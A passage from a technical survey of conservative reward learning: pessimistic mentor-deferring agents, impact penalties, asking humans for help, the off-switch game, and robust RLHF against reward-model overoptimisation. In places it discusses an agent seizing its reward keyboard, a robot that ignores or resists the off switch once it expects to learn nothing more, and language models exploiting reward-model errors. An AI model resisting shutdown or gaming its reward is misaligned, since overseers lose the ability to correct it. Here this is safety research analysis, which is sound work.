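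This agent can do more than copy its mentor. Cohen and Hutter consider a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time, because it learns from the rewards which action is better. The courier's apprentice never sees rewards, so it has no comparable evidence.

Some ambiguity remains even when the agent observes rewards. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), a forum post about the agent, describes two possible explanations of where its rewards come from. They might depend on how satisfied the operators are, or on which keys somebody presses on a particular computer. Both explanations fit the past rewards, because satisfied operators press the right keys. An agent that trusts only the second explanation might try to seize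 the keyboard. An agent that considers both will avoid this, because the first explanation predicts a low reward for upsetting the operators.

The agent is an idealisation that nobody could run except with very simple sets of models. Cohen also admits in the post that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah goes further, saying that such an agent may end up always deferring to its mentor, which would make it useless.

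This is compatible with the theorem that deferring dies out, because the theorem holds only in the limit and sets no deadline. An agent that defers for its first thousand years still satisfies it. Cohen expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts to act. Cohen and Hutter explain that nobody can give a general deadline because, in an unrestricted environment, one wrong move may be irreversible, so no agent can guarantee a limit on its total regret.

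### Learning which action is cautious

A mentor isn't always available, and the designer may not know which action is safe. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) try to have an agent learn this from its training data. They train many neural networks, each from a different random starting point, to predict rewards. The networks' predictions are similar in familiar situations but often differ in new ones.

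The agent then uses the *k*-of-*N* method. It repeatedly samples *N* of the networks, averages the *k* that are worst for its current policy, and adjusts the policy to do better against that average. With 1-of-20 it plans for roughly the worst 5% of cases, and with 10-of-10 it plans for the average. This objective is close to the risk measure that Brown and colleagues used for imitation learning.

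In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 point for naming it correctly and nothing for a mistake. It can also ask for help, which earns 0.25. After training, the researchers showed it pictures of clothes and letters. Suppose 60% of the networks classify a boot as a 5. The average predicted reward for answering 5 is then about 0.6, which is more than the reward for asking for help. But the lowest predictions for that answer are 0, so a cautious agent asks for help.

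The table shows how often the 1-of-20 agent asked for help.

| Pictures | One policy for all the pictures together | A separate policy for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 3% to 6% (range across methods) | 68% |

A conventional agent, which follows a single network's predictions, asked for help with clothes less than 2% of the time. On familiar digits, even the most cautious agents asked for help less than 2% of the time and named at least 96.9% of the digits correctly. The letters that the cautious agent didn't ask about, such as *o* and *s*, mostly looked like digits.

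The gap between the columns has the same cause as the difference in Lavaland between using one worst case per trip and one per step. The networks that are harshest across thousands of pictures aren't the harshest on every picture, so using a separate worst case for each picture makes the agent more cautious.

Other tasks had no obvious safe option. In one, naming digit *a* correctly earned *a* + 1 points and naming it wrongly lost (*a* + 2)/9, so a wrong 9 lost 1.22 points and a wrong 0 lost 0.22. On unfamiliar pictures, the cautious agents chose lower digits on average. In a variation, agents could also ask for help, and a signal showed whether it was available. Asking earned 0.05 points if it was and lost 1.22 if it wasn't. The cautious agents asked only when help was available, and otherwise switched to lower digits.

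In the last task, an agent drove on a small grid, earning points for distance and losing them for leaving the road or hitting obstacles. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, the conventional agents kept driving at nearly full speed, while the cautious ones slowed down and had fewer and gentler collisions. Some of the networks had learned from crashes beside the road to predict crashes on it, and the cautious agents gave those predictions more weight.

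The agents had to learn what was safe before they could be cautious. In a version of the first task with slightly noisy rewards, agents trained on 1% of the digits didn't ask for help more often as the researchers made them more pessimistic. They hadn't seen enough examples to learn that asking reliably gave a reward of 0.25. Agents trained on 10% of the digits did learn this. The experiments were also small, and the method requires known dynamics and an exact evaluation of each policy. Mohammedalamen and colleagues regard these as important limits.

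### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

All the methods so far estimate reward or copy behaviour. Attainable utility preservation, which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced, instead penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve later. The designer writes a proxy reward R and a list of auxiliary rewards R₁ to R_N, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward, Q_i(*s*, *a*) is the best return the agent could get if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that reward alone. As Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set it out, the agent maximises

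R(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σ |Q_i(*s*, *a*) − Q_i(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σ Q_i(*s*, *a*₀)

where *a*₀ is a baseline action, usually doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the second sum puts the penalty on a scale that doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that knocks over a vase or a detour that doesn't, and the designer has written three auxiliary rewards.

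| Action | Proxy reward | Attainable auxiliary returns | Total change from waiting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 10, 4, 9 | 7 | 1 − 7λ/30 |
| Detour | 0.9 | 10, 10, 9 | 1 | 0.9 − λ/30 |

The robot prefers the detour once λ is above 0.5, and stops moving altogether once λ is above 27. It avoids the shortcut because one of the auxiliary rewards happens to depend on an intact vase, not because anyone told it that vases matter.

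The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, so the robot also has a reason not to collect more resources or power than the task needs. The hope is that an action with large effects on many auxiliary rewards probably has a large effect on the true reward too. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that a single randomly generated auxiliary reward was enough for an agent to avoid many side effects in larger simulated worlds and still complete its task. This doesn't establish that random rewards would protect everything people care about.

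Overman and Bayati list three limits of the method: it requires computing the best return for every auxiliary reward, there is no known principled way to choose λ, and it gives no formal guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm.

### When the baseline does harm

Suppose a pan of oil catches fire next to the same robot. If the robot waits even one step, the fire spreads and each auxiliary return falls to 2. If it puts a lid on the pan, each stays at 10, and the proxy reward gives 1 point for saving the dinner. Compared with waiting, putting on the lid changes the attainable returns by a total of 24. Dividing this by the sum of the waiting returns, which is 6, gives a penalty of 4λ, so putting on the lid scores 1 − 4λ. Waiting scores 0. The robot therefore lets the fire spread whenever λ is above 0.25, but the designer had to set λ above 0.5 to save the vase.

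The penalty measures distance from what would happen if the robot did nothing, so preventing a disaster counts as a large effect. Penalising only reductions in the auxiliary returns would fix this, but it would also remove the penalty for gathering power. Overman and Bayati note that counting changes in both directions helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

Inaction is a poor baseline when a process is already under way, such as when a car is moving at speed or a patient depends on a pump. It can also become a poor baseline without warning. Asking for help was the safest action in one of Mohammedalamen and colleagues' tasks and the worst in another, depending on a single signal in the input. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the broader point that, in medicine and robotics, an adviser who stays safe by avoiding all action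 is of no practical use.

Overman and Bayati's method adjusts λ as the agent works, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones. They can guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of harm only if a high enough λ keeps harm low. Since a high enough λ makes the agent take the baseline action every time, the guarantee requires a safe baseline.

A person's policy is usually a better baseline than inaction because people react to fires, but they can react badly. Suppose 30% of people would throw water on burning oil, which makes the fire much worse. An agent that copies them does the same 30% of the time. For a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1, the bound on the probability of this disaster is 0.3/0.1 = 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter's agent may learn from the mentor that throwing water is normal, and their theorem doesn't cover events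 the mentor has already caused.

The assumption that a baseline is acceptable is still weaker than the assumptions needed to infer someone's values. The designer doesn't have to know why people act as they do, only that the results are tolerable. A long record without kitchen fires is some evidence of that, but only for similar kitchens and for harms that somebody noticed.

A designer who knows that water spreads an oil fire can remove "throw water" from the baseline before the agent sees it. To do that for every harmful habit, the designer would need a list of people's mistakes, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

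## Asking people and deferring to them

A designer doesn't need a complete list of people's mistakes if the agent can ask about the case it faces. In the lava-or-gold example, a robot that planned for the worst avoided an unfamiliar cell worth −5, 0 or +5, so it scored 8 points less than it could have whenever the cell was gold. If it asks whether the cell is dangerous and someone truthfully says no, the short path must be worth at least 7 points. The long path is worth 4, so the robot takes the short one without needing to know whether the cell is worth 0 or +5.

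### Asking only what affects the choice

Some questions are worth much more than others. The household robot that used minimax regret tidied the spare room, a choice whose largest possible regret was 12. Suppose it can first ask the owner one yes-or-no question and trust the answer.

| Question | Largest regret after "yes" | Largest regret after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you treasure the boxes? | 0 (wait) | 0 (clear out) |
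| Do you mainly want space? | 0 (clear out) | 1 (tidy) |
| Do you mainly want order? | 0 (clear out) | 12 (tidy) |

The first question removes all the regret. A "no" leaves two candidate rewards, but clearing out is the best option under both, so the robot doesn't need to find out which is true. The last question may achieve nothing, but a trustworthy answer can never increase the largest regret, because it only removes candidates and the robot could always stick with its earlier choice.

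Regan and Boutilier applied minimax regret to planning over many steps and built a procedure for asking questions on this basis. Each unknown reward starts with a lower and an upper bound. The agent asks whether the reward for a certain action in a certain state is at least the midpoint of its bounds, and the answer halves the interval.

They compare two ways to pick the reward to ask about. The first picks the reward with the widest interval. The second multiplies each interval's width by how often the reward would count, either under the agent's current policy or under the rival policy that makes the current one look worst, and picks the reward with the largest product. Suppose a reward in the attic lies between −50 and 50, but the agent wouldn't go there under either policy, while a reward in the spare room lies between 0 and 20 and the agent would collect it once under one of them. The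 agent would ask about the attic under the first rule and the spare room under the second, because 20 × 1 is more than 100 × 0.

In simulations, the second rule generally reduced regret with fewer questions, and the agent reached near-optimal policies while many rewards were still only loosely bounded. The questioning can stop as soon as the largest regret falls below the loss the designer will tolerate.

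### Active inverse reward design

*Active Inverse Reward Design* describes a method that chooses questions by how much they are expected to reveal about the whole reward function. In the paper's main example, Alice, who is designing an assistant that buys flights, would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward function counts only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight. She thinks she has finished, but she never mentioned overnight flights, and the assistant later books one.

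With ordinary inverse reward design, the assistant learns from Alice's final reward function only that the $7 flight was best. In the active version, it shows her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would choose a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but if they are otherwise alike, the overnight flight costs her the equivalent of $9, so she picks the reward function that would choose the daytime flight. The assistant can now infer that she dislikes flying overnight.

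The assistant looks for the set of reward functions with the highest expected information gain:

H(answer) − average over candidate rewards of H(answer, given that reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the assistant can't predict Alice's answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the assistant knew her true reward. A question she would answer by tossing a coin scores zero, because the two terms are equal.

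This rule scores the three questions about the spare room equally. If the three candidate rewards are equally likely, each question has a one-in-three chance of a "yes", so each gives about 0.92 bits of information. Regret differs between the questions because it depends on the choice the robot faces. Information gain makes more sense when the designer doesn't know what choices will come up later, as with an assistant that will see new flights every day.

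The researchers tested the method on a shopping task with 100 flights and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects. Simulated users answered 20 questions, and the assistant then maximised its average reward in new environments. In one comparison, asking about small, randomly picked sets of reward functions led to less regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Larger sets did better on the first question, because the assistant did not yet know which behaviour was best. Choosing the questions actively helped substantially more than picking them at random, and building each set one reward function at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random sets.

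The assistant can plan with every reward function in its pool before it talks to the user, so it doesn't have to plan again between questions. The questions can also be simpler than the reward the assistant is trying to learn. Users compared rewards that were weighted sums of features, and their answers let the assistant infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features.

All these questions concerned a single training environment, which might contain no lava. Liampas therefore has the robot collect environments as it encounters them and ask about them in batches. For each batch, the robot picks the one question that should most reduce its uncertainty across all the environments. The person answers that question separately for each environment, because a reward function that works well in one may work badly in another. The robot carries its updated beliefs into the next batch.

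Until it has learned enough, this robot either plans for the worst case at each step, as in Lavaland, or values each cell at its average reward minus a multiple of the variance of that reward. Liampas reports that on 12 × 12 grids this approach was more accurate and efficient than the earlier methods, and that the robot adapted quickly to terrain it had never seen.

The variance penalty can be stricter than planning for the worst case. If a cell is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, its average is 5 and its variance is 25. With a multiplier of 0.25, it scores 5 − 6.25 = −1.25, which is below its worst possible value of 0. Asking a question that revealed the cell's true value would remove the whole penalty.

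### The off-switch game

An agent can let a person decide instead of asking them and then deciding itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this choice in the off-switch game, where a robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person, who either lets it act or switches it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates and extends the game.

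Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the action's value, they allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, deferring is worth

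0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

| How often the person errs | Value of deferring | Most the robot should pay to defer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 4 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | Nothing, because acting is better |

A robot that acts at once is wrong 40% of the time, so deferring to a person helps only if the person is wrong less often. With these stakes, asking is worthwhile if the loss from asking is less than 10 times the difference between the two error rates.

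Suppose each question deducts 1.5 points, perhaps because it interrupts the person's work, and the person errs 20% of the time. Asking once is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is better than acting without asking. If the answer is yes, the probability that the action is good rises to about 86%. A second question would then be useless, because even a no would only lower the probability to 60%, and the robot would still act. If the first answer is no, the probability falls to about 27%, and a second question would add only about 0.7 points on average, less than the 1.5 it deducts. Either way, the robot should stop after one question.

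This calculation assumes that the person's errors are independent. But someone who has misunderstood the situation will probably give the same wrong answer twice, which makes repeating the question even less useful.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Now suppose the person has said yes but then reaches for the off switch. The robot treats this as a "no" and lowers the probability from 86% to 60%. It calculates that acting is still worth 2 points more than being switched off, so it will ignore the switch if it can.

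The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that is unsure of its reward defers because it expects to learn something from the person's decision. Once it expects to learn nothing more that could change its choice, it has no reason to defer, even if it is still uncertain or wrong about the reward. In the example, it would have overruled the person despite a 40% chance, by its own estimate, that the action would do harm. If it had also underestimated the person's reliability, it would have resisted when people most needed the switch.

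Benavoli and colleagues prove related results for a robot that learns from a person's stated preferences. If the person never errs, deferring is at least as good as anything the robot could do by itself. If the person sometimes errs and the robot is certain what they want, deferring is never the best choice. If the robot is penalised for sending messages and is certain what the person wants, it never defers, even to a person who never errs. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep control shouldn't penalise a robot for contacting them.

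They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility function never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty made similar decisions whether they calculated it roughly or more exactly. This is a good reason not to rely on a single estimate, but it doesn't solve Yudkowsky's problem, because more data will usually reduce the uncertainty.

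Under partial identification, more data can't remove all the uncertainty, so an agent that uses minimax regret may keep a reason to defer. In the off-switch game, acting and switching off each have a largest regret of 10, while deferring has a largest regret of 10*e* plus a penalty for asking, where *e* is the person's error rate. If *e* is 20% and the penalty is 1.5, deferring has a largest regret of 3.5, which is also lower than the 5 from tossing a coin between acting and switching off. The agent will keep deferring as long as its set of possible rewards includes one that makes the action harmful and one that makes it good, but it needs to know an upper limit on *e*.

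Another approach is to make a robot's obedience independent of what it could learn. Benavoli and colleagues suggest ranking compliance with a shutdown instruction above every other goal, so that the robot considers its task only when its options are equally compliant. A large bonus for complying wouldn't be enough. If the bonus is 100 points and each task is worth 10, a robot with 11 tasks to finish does better by resisting.

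Strict priority works best for an instruction as clear as "shut down". A robot that put "never kill anyone" first could not drive to fetch coffee, because every trip carries some risk of killing someone. Shutting down also has to be safe, which for an aircraft's autopilot means having a qualified pilot ready to take over. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build such a strict ranking into a real system.

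### Answers are behaviour too

So far the robot has known how often the person errs. Suppose it doesn't know this, and it asks about the same action thousands of times and hears "yes" 80% of the time. The action may be worth +10 to a person who errs 20% of the time, or −10 to a person who errs 80% of the time. Both explanations predict the same answers, so more questions of this kind can't distinguish them. The theorem that any reward fits any behaviour also applies to answers.

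Asking questions can narrow the identified set only if we assume something about how a person's answers relate to their values. If the person's error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, the largest possible regret from deferring is 10, which is no better than acting blindly. Assuming an error rate of at most 20% reduces this to 2, excluding any loss from asking, but the answers can't confirm that assumption.

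The simulated users in *Active Inverse Reward Design* answered according to the same choice model that the assistant assumed, so the experiments show how quickly the method learns when that assumption is right.

When the assumption is too weak, asking can even do harm. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, review I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. The theorem has several conditions. For example, the agent's actions must not affect the probabilities of the states it is unsure about, and the theorem can fail when the agent has a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

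For example, suppose the robot in the off-switch game is sure that the action has a 60% chance of being good, but has no idea whether the person's answers match the truth or reverse it. Before asking, acting is worth 2. After either answer, the probability that the action is good could be anything from 0 to 1, so a robot that plans for the worst case switches off. It gives up 2 points whichever answer it hears, even though asking carried no penalty. If it could assume that answers are right at least 70% of the time, it would act after a yes and switch off after a no, which is worth at least 3.

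### When a person can't compare the options

A questioner can also make a person's answers look mistaken by insisting on a choice. Suppose someone cares about both space and family history, and has no fixed way to trade one against the other. Clearing out the boxes scores 10 for space and 2 for history, while keeping them scores 4 and 8. If pressed to choose, they have to settle on a weight for each value, and those weights may differ from one day to the next, so their answer may change too.

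Benavoli and colleagues model the weight on the first value as random, with average *t* and a strength *s* that measures how steady it is. If the two options differ by *d*₁ on the first value and *d*₂ on the second, the chance that the person picks the first option is approximately

Φ( (*t* *d*₁ + (1 − *t*) *d*₂) / (τ |*d*₁ − *d*₂|) ), where τ² = *t*(1 − *t*)/*s*

and Φ is the same normal distribution function as in Stoye's rule. For the boxes, *d*₁ is 6 and *d*₂ is −6. With *t* = 0.6 and *s* = 24, τ is 0.1, and the formula gives Φ(1.2/1.2), or about 84%. The person will choose to keep the boxes on about one occasion in six. If clearing out were better by 6 on both values, they would choose it every time.

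A robot that assumes a single utility function will treat these reversals as mistakes. If it is also sure of the person's average preferences, it will conclude that it should never defer, even though the person has made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the usual way of collecting preferences for training language models has this flaw, because annotators must pick one of two answers and can't say that neither is better.

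One proposal is to let people say that they can't compare two options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. The robot then prefers one action to another only if the first dominates the second by the relevant standard, such as scoring higher on every function. There is a proof that no other action dominates deferring to a person who makes no errors, so the reversals no longer give the robot a reason to take over.

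The result is weaker than it may sound, because an action that nothing dominates is permissible but may not be the only permissible one. When the options are incomparable, the robot in the paper's model stays undecided and does nothing, so a designer who wants it to defer in those cases has to add that rule. The answer "I can't choose" is also ambiguous, since people may give it when their values conflict or when two options are too similar to tell apart.

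Some conflicts may disappear if the person has time to think. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who want the same rare orange. They seem to be in conflict until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. The same can happen within one person. Suppose the owner values clearing out the room at 5 points, then sees that it could be done by giving the boxes to a cousin (8 points) or by throwing them away (2 points). The 5 was a fair estimate if each had seemed equally likely, but the owner can now choose the option worth 8.

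London and Mohseni prove that refining one's values through reflection before acting has positive expected value under broad conditions. They assume that people don't expect reflection to make an option look better or worse on average, and they leave out any losses from the delay. If a robot treats every change in its owner's answers as noise, it will miss what the owner has worked out between answers.

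### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent that asks about every decision saves people no work, so it has to recognise when it needs help. Cohen and Hutter's agent compares its own plans with those it expects from its mentor, which takes an impractical amount of computation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a simpler test, in which the agent asks when a situation is too unlike those where the mentor has already shown what to do.

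The agent sees an input, such as a patient's chart, described by *n* numbers. It either picks an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action carries some chance of a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent never observes that chance. The central assumption, called local generalisation, is that copying what the mentor did for a similar input changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the two inputs.

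This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks about a vanishing share of its decisions can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and fall into 10,000 sections, and the safe action in one section gives no information about the safe action in any other. With *L* = 1, a wrong action can carry an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. Over a million decisions, an agent that asks 1,000 times has no information about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

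A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. Learning theorists measure this with the Littlestone dimension or the VC dimension. Either one must be finite, and with the VC dimension the inputs must also vary enough at random. The agent gives more weight to policies that agree with the mentor's past answers and mostly follows those, which keeps mistakes rare. It asks for help at random times. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks whenever the input is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take.

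As the number of decisions *T* grows, the agent becomes as likely as its mentor to avoid catastrophe, and the share of decisions on which it asks falls to zero, but this may take a very long time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on that share is *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2), where *n* is how many numbers make up each input. The bound reaches 1% after 10¹² decisions when *n* is 1, and after 10⁸⁴ when *n* is 10. The agent may ask much less often than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

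*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings and who must also earn a high reward. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average shortfall in reward per step, compared with its mentor, falls to zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help. The comparison starts both from the same state and lets each follow its own path. According to Plaut and colleagues, earlier guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's, instead measure the agent's performance from whatever state it has reached. An agent that has driven a car off a cliff would meet that standard if no driver could do better from the bottom.

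As with any baseline policy, the designer has to assume that the mentor's behaviour is acceptable. The agent must also measure similarity exactly, which Plaut calls unrealistic in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. Experiments with the video game CoinRun suggest how hard this is. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let agents hand over to a mentor for the rest of the level. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods was to ask when the agent had no strong preference for any action.

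The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so agents that took longer were more likely to get help. Plaut explains that this works only because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm. If going there were dangerous, help could come too late.

When nobody is available to ask, an agent can fall back on a policy it knows to be safe. Plaut describes a method that starts with familiar situations, gradually tries less familiar ones, and uses the safe policy in the rest. Its average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero if rewards change smoothly from one situation to the next and situations arrive independently.

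Language models can do something similar by quitting a task. Plaut reports a test of 12 models on 144 simulated software-tool tasks, with another model scoring safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the models when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment didn't test a prompt that only told the models to be careful, so some of the safety gain may have come from warning them about risk.

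## Robust training of language models with uncertain reward models

A language model writes millions of responses during training, too many for people to judge each one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a limited number of responses, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which response they would prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

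The reward model is a proxy reward, which developers usually fit with the Boltzmann model of comparisons, known in this field as the Bradley–Terry model. They also commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. If training makes every response the model now writes 100 times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6.

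### How optimising the proxy lowers quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a proxy reward model. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. As they optimised the language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

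One of their methods was to generate *n* responses and keep the one with the highest proxy score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. Choosing among 60,000 lowers it to about 1.16. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

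Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty had only the effect of stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

They found no clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

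√(min{log *M*, *K*})

The reason is that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and the best of *N* draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above average. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 22%. A developer should therefore let *K* grow with the logarithm of *M*, because slower growth wastes data and faster growth risks optimising the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested this rule with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

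### A set of plausible reward models

Since the proxy is only an estimate, a developer can keep a set of plausible reward models and train the language model to do acceptably under all of them. This set serves as the identified set, and the same rules for choosing apply. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), for example, includes a theoretical version that draws a confidence set around the best-fitting parameters of a reward model and maximises the lowest reward within it.

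The set of reward models used in robust training usually covers much less than an identified set, because it accounts only for the error in estimating a reward model from a limited sample.

Suppose annotators prefer longer answers because they look thorough, even when the extra text is useless. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million lets the developer estimate precisely how much annotators like length, but every reward model left in the set then rewards padding. The set never included a reward function that treats the preference for length as a mistake, although such a function, with a suitable planner, would fit the comparisons equally well.

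The earliest widely used sets of this kind were ensembles of separately trained reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: take the mean, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Here is how three reward models might score three answers, with a variance multiple of 1.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance |
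|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Oddly formatted | 10, 10, 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Padded | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Averaging the three reward models' scores selects the answer with odd formatting, even though one model gives it a low score. The two cautious rules avoid that answer but select the padded one, because all three models overrate length to the same degree.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments by Coste and co-authors in 2024 showed that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation. It also reports that Eisenstein and co-authors found that language models still exploit errors shared by every member of the ensemble.

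### Two responses and a budget for error

An ensemble contains only a few reward models, chosen partly by accident. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead defines a set of possible rewards directly. For each prompt, the set contains every list of rewards whose total distance from the proxy's scores is at most a limit δ.

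Formally, the set contains probability distributions over reward functions, to allow for users who disagree. The Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the smallest average change that turns one distribution into another, measures the set's size. Since a policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward of each response, the problem reduces to one with a limit on how much the scores can change.

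Suppose the proxy scores two responses to a prompt 2 and 1, and δ is 2. The true rewards could be 4 and 1, for instance, or 0 and 1, or 1 and 2. The first response could therefore be better than the second by as much as 3 points or worse by as much as 1.

| Chance of giving each response | Lowest expected reward | Regret if the first is better by 3 | Regret if the second is better by 1 | Largest regret |
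|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The maximin policy is an even split. The worst case subtracts the whole budget from whichever response is more likely, so the policy does best by making both equally likely. If the proxy had scored the responses 1 and 2 instead, the split would still be 50/50, so the ranking does not affect the decision.

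The minimax-regret policy is to give the first response 75% of the time and the second 25%, by the same calculation that led the health authority to split its patients. This hedges against the second response being better but still uses the proxy's ranking. By this standard, an even split is worse than trusting the proxy completely and always giving the first response, because it could lose 1.5 points rather than 1.

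With a budget below 1, both rules give the first response every time, since no allowed error could reverse the ranking. Once the budget passes 1, maximin switches immediately to a 50/50 split, while minimax regret approaches that split gradually, giving the first response 75% of the time at a budget of 2 and 55% at a budget of 10.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all the responses correctly, the minimax-regret policy has at least as high a true reward as the maximin policy, even if the proxy's scores are badly scaled. This can fail when the ranking is wrong. For instance, if the true rewards in the example are 1 and 2, the 75/25 split loses 0.75 points on average, while the even split loses only 0.5.

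### Turning the rule into a training method

Minimax regret is often hard to compute, but this set has a convenient structure. If the language model can choose its response to each prompt independently, each prompt becomes a separate problem. The worst case for regret can then put the entire budget on a single response, the one with the highest value of

proxy score − δ × probability of giving the response

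The method adds a bonus of δ to the reward for a response that scores well but that the language model rarely gives, so the model gives it more often.

Suppose the model gives the first response 95% of the time. The formula gives 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 for the first response and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the second. The second response has the higher value, so it gets a bonus of 2, which raises its reward to 3, and training makes it more likely. At an even split, the values are 1 and 0, so the first response gets the bonus. At 75/25, both values are 0.5, so neither response has priority.

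A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues sample 16 for each prompt and divide the bonus among them, giving most of it to those with the highest values. They also increase the budget as the model moves away from its starting point, because the proxy is probably less accurate for unfamiliar responses. Otherwise, training follows group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They add no KL penalty.

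Sampling also avoids a problem with very large budgets. In theory, as δ grows, the minimax-regret policy approaches giving every possible response the same probability, and nearly all of a language model's possible responses are gibberish. The practical method spreads probability only over responses the model wrote.

### Robust regret against worst-case value

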